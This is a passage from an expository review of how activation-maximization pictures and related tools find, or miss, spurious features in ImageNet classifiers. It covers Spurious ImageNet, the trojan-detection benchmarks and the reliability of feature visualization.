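Checking 2,048 components for each class would have been impractical, so Neuhaus and colleagues made pictures for only the 128 components with the largest variance. They kept the ten whose pictures the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to the class. The search maximises only the component, not the probability of the class, so when the classifier is confident about a picture that shows mainly a feeder, this suggests that the feeder alone is enough for it to predict the class.

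A machine-learning researcher then inspected the ten components for each class. The screen showed the synthesised picture, the five training photographs of the class with the highest α, and a heatmap for each image marking the regions that influenced the component. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if all three conditions held:

1. The synthesised picture mainly shows an object that does not belong to the class.
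2. The five training photographs consistently show that object.
3. The heatmaps lie mainly off the class object.

Each class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person reviewed them and removed those the two disagreed on, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so they could remove false positives but not add features the researcher had missed.

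### Photographs of feeders without hummingbirds

The study's check on real photographs is more convincing. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million images of OpenImages, a public photograph collection, by α for a suspected component. From the top 625 that the robust model assigned to the class, they kept those that did not contain the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 photographs ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car") for each of the four classes they describe in most detail. Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so they added pictures of feeders from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

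All four classifiers labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus and other plants "koala", and jets of water "fireboat". They chose "hummingbird" even when the feeders had bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Fountains also have water jets, but jets are more common in the fireboat training photographs, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

These photographs are good evidence that the failures exist, because they are real and unedited, and four different classifiers make the same mistake on them. They also ease the worry that biases found in a robust model may be peculiar to it. But they can't be used to estimate how often classifiers mistake an empty feeder for a hummingbird, because the researchers kept only the photographs that were misclassified. A smaller collection, made without using any classifier, gives a rough idea. It had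 ten images each of feeders without hummingbirds, canals or buildings without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The robust model labelled six of the feeder images "hummingbird", eight of the canal or building images "gondola" and seven of the flag images "flagpole". Ten images per group are too few to estimate a rate well, but these errors are clearly not rare for that model.

### How classifiers score on Spurious ImageNet

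Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the 322 features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. For each feature, the set has 75 photographs that contain the feature but not the object. It includes a photograph only if two people agreed that it met this description and at least two of the four classifiers assigned it to the object's class.

The set includes two classes in which biases were already suspected. For "dumbbell", it contains photographs of athletes without dumbbells. This supports the guess that Mordvintsev and colleagues made in 2015 when they saw arms in their pictures, though they studied different networks. For "academic gown", it contains photographs of women who are not wearing one. This fits the mortarboard result, since both suggest that a person without a gown can trigger the class, but it doesn't answer the question about skin colour.

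The set's main measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a classifier gives a class a higher probability for a random ordinary test photograph of that class than for a random Spurious ImageNet photograph for the same class. The ordinary photograph usually contains the object, so a classifier that ignores the spurious feature should score close to 1. Guessing would score 0.5. The scores below are averages over the 100 classes.

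| Classifier | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k first, then 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k first, then 1,000 classes | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k first, then 1,000 classes | 0.921 |

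Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, helps considerably, raising ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910. A likely reason is that the larger version has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network must learn to distinguish them from the objects they accompany. Models trained on other very large collections, including billions of captioned web images, do no better than those in the last rows. Classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remain difficult even after the extra training.

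A classifier can also have a high AUC while mislabelling most of the photographs without the object, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. One ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it gave the label "quill" to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting but no quill.

The choice of photographs also affects the scores. The robust ResNet50 is one of the four classifiers used to choose them, which lowers its score. This probably isn't the main reason its score is low, because another robust ResNet50 that wasn't used to choose them scored 0.651. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) found that some of the photographs do not mislead other classifiers, which is unsurprising because only two of the original four had to agree.

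The models in the table date from 2023 or earlier. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words, on the same 100 classes and two other image collections. It found that all five models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, relied substantially on spurious cues. Instead of activation maximization, it used GPT-4 to propose objects that often accompany the target and an object detector to sort real photographs by whether those objects were present.

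### Single units instead of components

An annotation project called Salient ImageNet catalogued spurious features across ImageNet before Neuhaus and colleagues did. It first covered 232 classes, and Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended it to all 1,000 in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They took the five units in the last hidden layer of a robust ResNet50 that contributed most to each class on average, and asked people to label them. The labellers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, about one in eight, and these pairs covered 357 classes. The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

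People labelled a unit by looking at the five training photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of those photographs, and "feature attacks", which are versions of the photographs altered to activate the unit more. A feature attack is a form of activation maximization, but it starts from a real photograph that already shows the feature. Neuhaus and colleagues started from a grey image, which is a stricter test because the search has to produce a feature that the starting image lacks.

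To check whether the spurious features mattered, Wang and colleagues ranked the validation photographs of each class by how strongly the spurious units responded, and compared accuracy on the top ten and the bottom ten. All 89 models they tested were less accurate when the features were missing, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also tended to have large gaps for the same classes (the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69). The researchers take this as a sign that the training data matter more than the training method.

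Part of the gap may have another cause, because an otter on land may also be farther from the camera or in an unusual pose, and the ranking doesn't separate these effects from that of the spurious cue. For 15.7% of the classes, models were less accurate when the spurious cue was more prominent. The spurious cue for "car wheel" is the body of a car, and models were 54.2 points less accurate on the photographs where it was most prominent than on those where it was least prominent. A car body is a core feature for several car classes, and many of these photographs show an entire car.

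The two catalogues disagree about quite a lot. Neuhaus and colleagues list fewer features, partly because their criteria are stricter. Salient ImageNet required only that a majority of five people agree that a unit's heatmap lay off the object. Yet Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for "hummingbird", "freight car" or "koala", although its own robust model also scores poorly on the Spurious ImageNet photographs for those classes. When Neuhaus and colleagues inspected that model's five most important units for "hummingbird", they found that the units responded to much the same photographs and that none picked out the feeder. Their components are at right angles to each other by construction, which makes such repetition less likely. Neither list is complete, and a class missing from both may still have a bias.

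Wang and colleagues also applied their method to the celebrity portraits in CelebA. Some units that mattered for hair colour responded to faces, and the photographs that activated them most showed people of similar skin colour. Wang and colleagues infer that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair and is likely to fail on blond people with brown skin. This is plausible but, like Carloni's llama example, still needs a direct test.

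### What the synthesised pictures contributed

These studies vary a lot in how much they rely on synthesised pictures. Carloni's evidence consists almost entirely of synthesised pictures. In the gown study, both predictions came from synthesised pictures, but all the evidence for them came from real photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues derived the components from real training photographs before generating any pictures. They then used the pictures to narrow 128 components per class to ten and to set one of the three conditions for labelling. They say that the components and their highest-scoring photographs are in principle enough to identify spurious features, and that the pictures are most useful for judging how harmful a feature is. They don't report how many of the 322 a person would have found without the pictures, so we can't measure the pictures' contribution. In Salient ImageNet,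 according to Neuhaus and colleagues, people relied on the feature attacks only when the heatmaps were inconclusive. Both catalogues used only real photographs for confirmation.

Other methods can point to possible biases without synthesising activation-maximising images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes what individual units respond to and checks which of them contribute to a class. For "ox", two classifiers seemed to rely on carts and savanna, and one of them also on people, palm trees and copyright watermarks. The researchers generated images of these things without an ox, and both classifiers had some trouble distinguishing them from images of real oxen, with AUCs below 0.9 for the combination of a person, a cart and savanna. Carloni's picture for "ox" showed only horns, hair and the animal's head. It came from a different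 network, so both results may be right, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a picture that shows only the animal as proof that the class has no bias.

### Confirming a suspected bias

To confirm a bias, a researcher first needs a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "adding a face will make the classifier mistake mortarboards for gowns". "The classifier uses faces" would be too vague, but this prediction specifies the feature, the class and the error, and the researcher can refute it with a few dozen photographs.

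Hosseini and colleagues set out a suitable design, which sorts images into four sets according to whether the object and the cue are each present. Comparing the two sets with the object shows how much recognition suffers when the cue is missing, and comparing the other two shows how many false alarms the cue causes. In one of their examples, Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often for street scenes as for unrelated images.

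Both comparisons matter, but the ImageNet studies mostly made only one. Wang and colleagues measured what happens when the cue is missing. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of the cue without the object, but their test set has no matching photographs without either, so it is hard to tell how much of a false-alarm rate is due to the cue. A classifier that labels many unrelated pictures "hummingbird" would often mislabel feeders too. *From What to How* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, addresses this by reporting two AUCs. The first measures how well a model separates a class from images that show only the spurious feature, and the second how well it separates the class from everything else. If both are low, the model is bad at recognising the class in general.

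The photographs should be found without using the classifier under test. Photographs chosen because they fool a classifier prove that it can fail, but measuring how often it fails requires an unfiltered sample. The sample must also be large enough to detect the expected effect. By the same calculation as for the gown, detecting a gap as large as the one for mortarboards takes about 46 photographs per group, while detecting a drop from 70% to 65% takes nearly 1,400 per group.

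When many suspected features are tested, some can show large gaps in accuracy by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 32 features, none of which has any effect, with 50 photographs per group and accuracy of about two-thirds. The standard error is again about 9.5 points, and the largest of 32 independent gaps will typically be about 19 points. Hosseini and colleagues pick the feature with the largest gap for each object, and they compare their results with a random baseline to show that chance can't account for them. A simpler safeguard is to choose the feature using one set of photographs and measure its effect on another.

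Finally, photographs with and without a cue tend to differ in other ways, as the otters and the mortarboards show. Editing a single photograph, as Augustin and colleagues did with the sand around the fiddler crab, keeps most other things constant. But edits can create new problems. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that masking an object leaves its outline visible, while covering it with a box can hide much of the scene. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds in both edited and natural photographs. For the academic gown, testing both would require at least 220 natural photographs per group, copies edited to change only the skin colour, and a further set of photographs of people with no gown visible.

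## How often does the method find a bias that is known to be there?

Neuhaus and colleagues listed 322 harmful spurious features in ImageNet classes, but nobody knows how many exist in total, so we can't calculate what fraction they found. To measure a hit rate, researchers therefore plant a known association in a classifier, generate pictures for the affected class, and ask people who don't know what was planted to identify the feature from the pictures.

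### Twelve planted associations

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 known biases in a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further on photographs, a small share of them altered or relabelled, until each of the chosen features made it pick an unrelated class. Security researchers call such an association a trojan, and the feature that sets it off a trigger. Four triggers were small pictures pasted onto a photograph, four were visual styles that changed the whole photograph, and four were everyday objects that happened to appear in it. The objects resemble natural biases most closely. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would have given little sign of the trojans.

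Casper and colleagues then compared nine ways of making pictures. For each association, each method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that did best on that method's objective. A different group of 100 people looked at each method's images and chose each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods.

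All nine methods search for something that raises the score of the affected class, but they differ in what the search can draw:

- Feature visualization came in four versions. Two maximised the class logit, and two maximised internal units that contribute strongly to it. In each pair, one version built the image from Fourier waves. The other used a CPPN, a small network that computes the colour at each position and whose weights the search adjusts.
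- Adversarial patches are small synthesised pictures that make a classifier choose a given class wherever they appear in a photograph. One version adjusts the patch's pixels. Two others draw the patch with an image generator, and the search adjusts either the generator's internal values or the generator itself.
- TABOR, a security tool, looks for a change to a small part of a photograph that has the same effect.
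- SNAFUE starts from generated patches, looks for real pictures that cause similar activations, and keeps those that fool the classifier best.

The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger, averaged within each type.

| Method | Pasted pictures | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier, internal units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
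| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| CPPN, internal units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Patch, pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Patch, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Patch, adjusted generator values | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The Fourier version of activation maximization, long the usual baseline, did no better than guessing. The CPPN version maximised the same logit of the same network but scored 37%, so changing how the image was represented was enough to triple the score. Someone who saw nothing suspicious in the Fourier images would have had no grounds for calling this classifier unbiased.

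Scores also varied widely between associations, which the averages don't show. With CPPN images of the class logit, 97%, 75% and 73% of people identified three of the pasted pictures, but only 1% identified the fourth. These images scored 4% or less for five of the 12 associations. For one of the objects, 98% of people chose correctly from patches made by adjusting the generator's values, but only 1% did from patches made by retraining the generator. A score of 1% is far below chance, so the images must have led people to a wrong option. In a real audit, images like these would lead people to suspect a false bias and miss the true one.

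With 100 evaluators, each result has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, but 12 associations are too few for a precise average. For the CPPN images of the class logit, the standard error across associations is about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 37% average therefore runs from about 13% to 62%, if we treat the 12 associations as a sample of those that someone might have planted.

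For every pasted picture and every object, at least one of the nine methods led 69% or more of its evaluators to the right answer. Yet evaluators who saw the images from all nine methods averaged only 58% for pasted pictures and 81% for objects, presumably because they had to decide which images to rely on. Their overall score of 49% was not significantly better than the best single method's 47%.

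No method reliably found style biases. This matters for natural biases too, because some may affect the whole image rather than an object in it. For example, X-rays from different hospitals' machines may differ slightly in texture or contrast.

In some ways the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers knew which class to examine, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 to choose from. The evaluators could also choose from a list that contained the answer. Casper and colleagues point out that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so natural faults may be harder to find. But the test was harder in one way, because each trigger had nothing to do with its class, so the evaluators couldn't use common sense. In a real audit, someone who sees diamond-shaped mesh next to a llama can guess that it is a zoo fence.

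The test can't measure false alarms, because every question had a planted trigger as its answer and nobody saw pictures from an unaffected class. Casper and colleagues also had CLIP, a model that matches images to text, answer the same questions. People did better and more consistently, which is a reason to be cautious about automating the task. Newer models that read images may do better than CLIP, but this would also need testing against known answers.

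### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a public contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants had six months to beat the 49% that people had reached with all nine sets of images. An improved version of the retrained generator set a new record. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation last of the four successful entries, though the order may not be a ranking.

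A second challenge was to name four more everyday objects that the organisers had planted and kept secret. Entrants could use any method and had no list of options. Two of the five entries named all four objects. Prototype Generation and one other entry named three, and an entry that used SNAFUE named one. Prototype Generation's wrong guess was fairly close, as it was a different kind of plant from the correct one.

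Both entries that named all four objects compared the altered classifier with an unaltered one. One of them, TextCAVs, produces no pictures. It estimates how sensitive a class score is to a concept described in words, then ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the altered classifier is. Comparing the two classifiers removes everything they have in common, including most of what an ordinary ImageNet model has learned about the class. An auditor who suspects a natural bias rarely has an unbiased copy of the same classifier, so these two results probably overstate what the methods could do in practice.

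Tagade and Rumbelow had to change their method for the competition because maximising the class logit tended to hide the planted features behind stronger ones that the network had learned from ordinary photographs of the class. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which depends on a vector's direction but not its size, and used a term that rewards variety among the images, in the hope that some would show the planted feature. The stronger features still tended to dominate. They thought reliable detection would probably require larger batches of images and careful tuning of the variety term, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

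### What this means for weak biases

A small calculation shows how maximising a logit can hide a bias. Suppose a classifier accepts either of two features as sufficient, so that

logit = max(2 × object, 1.5 × cue)

and the input has a fixed length of 1. The best input is the object alone, which scores 2. The cue doesn't appear in it at all, even though an image of the cue alone would score 1.5. If the two features add up instead, as in 2 × object + 0.2 × cue, the best input does contain the cue, but only a tenth as much of it as of the object, and a viewer could easily overlook it.

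A bias too faint to notice in a picture made by activation maximization can still change the classifier's decisions. If a cue adds 1 to a class's logit and the other logits stay the same, it raises a 50% probability to 73%. That would rarely change the decision for a clear photograph of a llama, but it could for a blurred one. A generated picture that shows only the class itself is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is unbiased, and it is weakest as evidence against the moderate biases that ordinary testing is also likely to miss.

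However, the competition may exaggerate this problem. Natural spurious features usually appear together with the class in the training photographs, like the arms that hold dumbbells, while the planted triggers mostly appeared without it. A network may treat a planted trigger as separate evidence for the class, as in the first formula, but combine a natural cue with the object, as in the second. Weaker associations also weren't always harder to find among the secret objects. Prototype Generation identified one that changed the classifier's prediction in only 17.6% of photographs and missed the most effective one, which did so in 40%, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

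### Age classifiers with and without a gender imbalance

*DEXTER*, which turns synthesised images into a written report, includes a test with a more ordinary bias. The test used two classifiers trained to distinguish faces of people aged 20–29 from those of people aged 50–59. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection of more than 100,000 faces balanced across seven demographic groups. One classifier's training set had equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The other's had more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one, which made gender a spurious feature.

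The developers generated four reports, one for each combination of age group and classifier. People rated the reports for accuracy, clarity and ease of interpretation on a scale from 1 to 5. The reports on the imbalanced classifier averaged 4.20 for the younger group and 4.10 for the older, while those on the balanced classifier averaged 3.89 and 3.88. A language model also rated the reports, giving an average of 4.48.

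Second, the developers ran real training photographs through the same captioning and reporting steps and compared the resulting reports with those based on synthesised images. A program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning gave 0.92 and 0.91 for the imbalanced classifier and 0.85 and 0.91 for the balanced one.

Neither evaluation gives a rate of misses or false alarms. The human raters knew about the imbalance before they read the reports, so a high rating means only that a report seemed accurate to someone who already had the answer. A reader without that knowledge might not have discovered the gender bias. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because any two reports about age and faces written by the same language model will have a lot in common. Comparing the report on the imbalanced classifier with the report on the balanced training photographs would be more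 informative. If that pair also scored about 0.9, the measure would mostly reflect the shared topic and format.

The balanced classifier could have been the start of a test for false alarms, which matter a lot when an audit covers many classes. Suppose 230 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a bias, and a method detects 47% of these but also flags 10% of the other 770. It would produce 108 correct warnings and 77 false ones, so about two in five warnings would be wrong. The 10% is invented because these studies don't measure the false alarm rate. Measuring it would require many classifiers, some balanced and some not, and readers who don't know which is which. Even if 30 balanced classifiers produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

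### Synthesised images compared with photographs

The simplest alternative to a synthesised best input is to look at the real photographs that score highest. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people images that activated one channel of an ImageNet classifier very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers also came almost four seconds faster with real photographs.

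Real photographs also worked better when people saw only one example, by 73% to 65%. Experts in neural networks did no better than other participants. The experiments were small, with 10 people in the first and 23 in the second, but the second replicated the first.

This comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the example and test photographs came from the same collection. A feature that merely accompanied the true cause in the examples would usually accompany it in the test too, so someone who confused the two would still get the right answer. People therefore had no chance to benefit from the main supposed advantage of synthesised images. The later experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* gave them that chance, and synthesised images still did no better than photographs.

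The 2020 study synthesised its images with the Fourier method, which did no better than chance on the planted associations. A channel may respond mainly to one kind of feature, while a class score depends on many, so showing what a channel detects is easier than exposing one unusual influence on a class. If suitable photographs are available, the highest-scoring ones are worth checking as well as the synthesised images, but they won't help if the collection doesn't contain the feature that causes the problem.

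### Other tools for finding unknown biases

Heatmaps are probably the most familiar alternative. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on photographs containing a pasted trigger, and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier. Casper and colleagues single out one exception, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the classifier's score changes. The test favoured heatmaps because it supplied images containing the trigger, and a heatmap can't locate a trigger without such an image.

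More recent tools examine a classifier's mistakes. Vitry and colleagues use photographs labelled by class and don't need labels for the bias. For each class, they break the network's activations into a small number of recurring patterns, such as feathers or waves. For each misclassified photograph, they then calculate a small change to the activations that would help correct the mistake. If the classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, the change should add the water pattern for a waterbird that the classifier missed and remove it for a landbird mistaken for a waterbird.

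A pattern's bias score is the average of these two rates. If the correction switches on the water pattern in 30 of 40 missed waterbirds and switches it off in 12 of 20 mistaken landbirds, the score is (0.75 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.675. The researchers treat any pattern that scores above 0.55 as suspect. On the Waterbirds photographs, the image patches that best matched the suspect patterns were, on average, more than 80% background. The suspect patterns had an average correlation of 0.39 with the known background label, compared with 0.15 for the other patterns.

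The tool was less successful on CelebA, where the average correlation with gender was 0.16 for suspect patterns and 0.12 for the rest. Vitry and colleagues think that gender is spread too widely over a face for a method based on small patches to capture. They also tested unbiased classifiers on coloured digits, and no pattern scored above 0.7, though false alarms between 0.55 and 0.7 remain possible. The tool also needs enough misclassified photographs, so it won't reveal a bias that hasn't caused errors in the available data.

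Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, try to find such biases from the classifier's weights. Their method uses a model that represents images and words as lists of numbers in the same space. Each class starts with the list for its own name, and training then moves it. If the list for "fire truck" has moved towards "firemen", the classifier has probably learned to associate the two. To rank a concept c for a class k, they calculate

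score = w_k · c − min_j (w_j · c)

where w_k is the trained list for the class, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the minimum is over all classes. A concept scores highly if it fits this class much better than it fits the least similar one. The method doesn't need a photograph of firemen without a truck, but it does need the training data, because the candidate concepts come from captions of the training photographs.

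To check a suspected bias, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl. The classifier recognised the bird in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". They say that the images don't show fire trucks. An image generator could still add parts of a truck or shrink the bird when a prompt mentions firemen, so real photographs would make the result more convincing.

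## When do the pictures mislead?

A picture made by activation maximization can mislead in two ways. In a miss, the classifier relies on a spurious feature that the picture doesn't show. In a false alarm, the picture shows a feature that has little or no effect on the classifier's decisions about real photographs. The two errors have different causes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

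### Misses

Suppose a classifier computes

logit = max(3a, 2b)

where a is the strength of a llama in the image and b is the strength of a fence, both between 0 and 1. It answers "llama" whenever the logit exceeds 1.5. The highest possible logit is 3, at a = 1. There 2b can't exceed 2, so a stronger fence changes nothing and nothing in the search pushes b up. Yet a fence with no llama scores 2 at full strength, and any fence stronger than 0.75 is enough to trigger the class.

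The earlier example of two sufficient features fixed the length of the input, so a cue could appear only if the object became weaker. Here the image has room for both the object and the fence at full strength, but the fence is still missing, so relaxing the constraints on the search wouldn't reveal it.

A different starting point might reveal the fence. If 2b is larger than 3a at the start, the search raises b instead of a and stops at b = 1, a local peak with a logit of 2. This happens for a third of all combinations of a and b, so someone who ran many searches could find the fence if they also kept the lower-scoring pictures. Real starting points are less varied than this, because random noise contains neither llamas nor fences. Erhan and colleagues found that most of their random starts led to much the same pattern. Runs from the same starting noise may well all climb the same peak, though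 Carloni regards the variation between them as useful for exploring what a class unit has learned.

Many ordinary classes have several distinct appearances, and so resemble the formula above. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of "grocery store", which has to cover both rows of produce and a shopfront seen from the car park. A single search may draw only one of these, or fragments of several. Their method makes a separate picture for each appearance:

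1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record how each one activates the 4,096 units of a late layer.
2. Compress these records to two dimensions and divide the photographs into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start an ordinary search from that blurred average instead of from noise.

The pictures for "movie theater" included rows of seats inside and a lit façade outside. Those for "bow tie" included ties on people and on cats, and those for "fishing reel" included reels beside fish and people holding rods in front of water. The people, fish and water could be spurious cues, and a single picture of a reel might show none of them.

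However, starting from photographs can also cause false alarms. Suppose the logit is 3a, so the fence has no effect, and the averaged photographs start the search at b = 0.8. The search leaves b unchanged, so the finished picture still contains the fence. Similarly, a fish beside a reel might be there because the classifier responds to fish, or only because the starting photographs contained one. The method also can't start from a cue that the available photographs of the class lack.

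### False alarms

Even a search that starts from nothing can exaggerate a weak feature. Suppose that

logit = 3a + 0.2b

with a and b again between 0 and 1. The best input has both at full strength, so a viewer would see a llama and an equally prominent fence. But the fence adds only 0.2 to the logit. If the other logits stay the same, this raises a probability of 50% to 55%. With a limit on the input's overall length, as in the earlier examples, the fence would have been only a fifteenth as strong as the llama. Once a search pushes features up against fixed limits, the picture no longer shows how much each one matters.

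An extreme input also may not resemble anything the classifier is given in use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observed that synthesised images usually activate units much more strongly than natural images do. The gap was smaller in an adversarially robust model, where a few units responded slightly more strongly to some natural images than to synthesised ones. A feature that raises the logit only at strengths no photograph reaches can dominate the picture without affecting the classifier's decisions on ordinary images.

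The pictures can also show things other than the target. Görgün and colleagues point out that activation maximization doesn't discourage features that merely accompany the target, such as the grass around an animal. Parts of the image may also be leftover noise that the search hardly changed, so Görgün and colleagues use a mask to show only the areas it changed most. An image prior can add content of its own, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the same warning about hand-designed constraints.

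Viewers can also misread the pictures. A patch of diamond shapes might be wire mesh or reptile skin, and someone who already suspects a bias involving zoo enclosures will probably see mesh. The method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and changes it to raise a chosen class score, while a penalty keeps the internal activations close to those of the original. The paper applies this to a photograph of an iguana, using the classes whose scores the iguana lowered most. One was "school bus", and the photograph changed substantially. A viewer could easily conclude that the model had detected something bus-like in the iguana, although the iguana was evidence against a bus. The method therefore adds a heatmap that hides changes in places that did not contribute to the class score in the original photograph.

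They also tested whether their pictures helped people predict how strongly a unit would respond to new photographs, using photographs that excited the unit for unusual reasons. People chose correctly 58.4% of the time with these pictures, 55.9% with the unit's highest-scoring photographs and 50.3% with no explanation; guessing would give 50%. The benefit was small, and although the paper reports a significant improvement (p = 0.021), that is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 percentage points for each condition.

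### Do the pictures work on the network as photographs do?

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone could change a unit's pictures without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. Their formal definition states the converse, that a method m is unreliable if there are two units u and v that behave differently but have m(u) = m(v).

Activation maximization can miss a bias because a classifier with the bias and one without it can have the same best input. If a measures evidence of a llama and b measures evidence of a fence, the classifiers max(3a, 2b) and 3a can both respond most strongly to a llama without a fence, but only the first mistakes an empty enclosure for a llama.

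Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualizations are uninformative while its accuracy barely changes. They conclude that feature visualization isn't a reliable way to audit a model someone else trained.

The experiment on an ordinary, unaltered network is more important, because most developers aren't trying to deceive anyone. If a picture explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by measuring path similarity in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two lists of activations are ranked, ignoring the size of each activation.

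Suppose four units respond to a photograph with activations of 9, 4, 1 and 0, and to a synthesised picture with 30, 2, 8 and 5. Ranking the activations from highest to lowest gives the units ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the photograph and 1, 4, 2 and 3 for the synthesised picture. The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6 / (4 × 15) = 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

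The researchers chose ten classes at random and synthesised ten pictures for each with the Fourier method. In each layer they compared photographs with other photographs of the same class, with photographs of different classes, and with the pictures synthesised for their class. They used only a sample of the possible pairs, because the full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They then rescaled the results for each layer:

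score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

A picture scores 1 if it is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else is.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

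An ordinary change of dataset can't explain why the pictures failed, even though they differ from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the upper and lower limits with two other collections, one of newer photographs of the ImageNet classes and one of photographs of objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs from the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than the synthesised pictures were to photographs.

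It is less clear how much the result matters for finding biases. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a line drawing of a cat would differ from a photograph in those layers but still show what a cat looks like. Geirhos and colleagues accept such low-level differences, but they argue that layers which respond to parts of objects should respond similarly to the Fourier pictures and to photographs, and many of those layers did not. This is good evidence that the Fourier pictures raise the class score in an unusual way, but some of their features may still be relevant to photographs. The result also covers only one network and one way of making pictures.

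A picture that passes the path-similarity test can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would follow a natural path through the network and pass, even though the unit ignores the cow. Path similarity can therefore expose unnatural pictures without separating core features from spurious ones that always accompany them.

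### What a best input leaves open

Better search methods might solve some of these problems, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect one could achieve. They give the user an input with the highest possible score, an input with the lowest, and both scores. The score and every part of the input lie between 0 and 1. The user must predict the score of any new input from only this information and whatever they already know about the kind of function involved.

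Without looking at any picture, the user can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores and never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem is that for neural networks in general, no strategy based on the two inputs can guarantee a smaller error.

An example with one input number shows why. Suppose two functions both score 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. A user who sees only the end points can't tell them apart, but at x = 0.5 the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. Any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The second theorem covers an easier question, whether a new input scores closer to the maximum or to the minimum, but the user can't answer that at x = 0.5 either.

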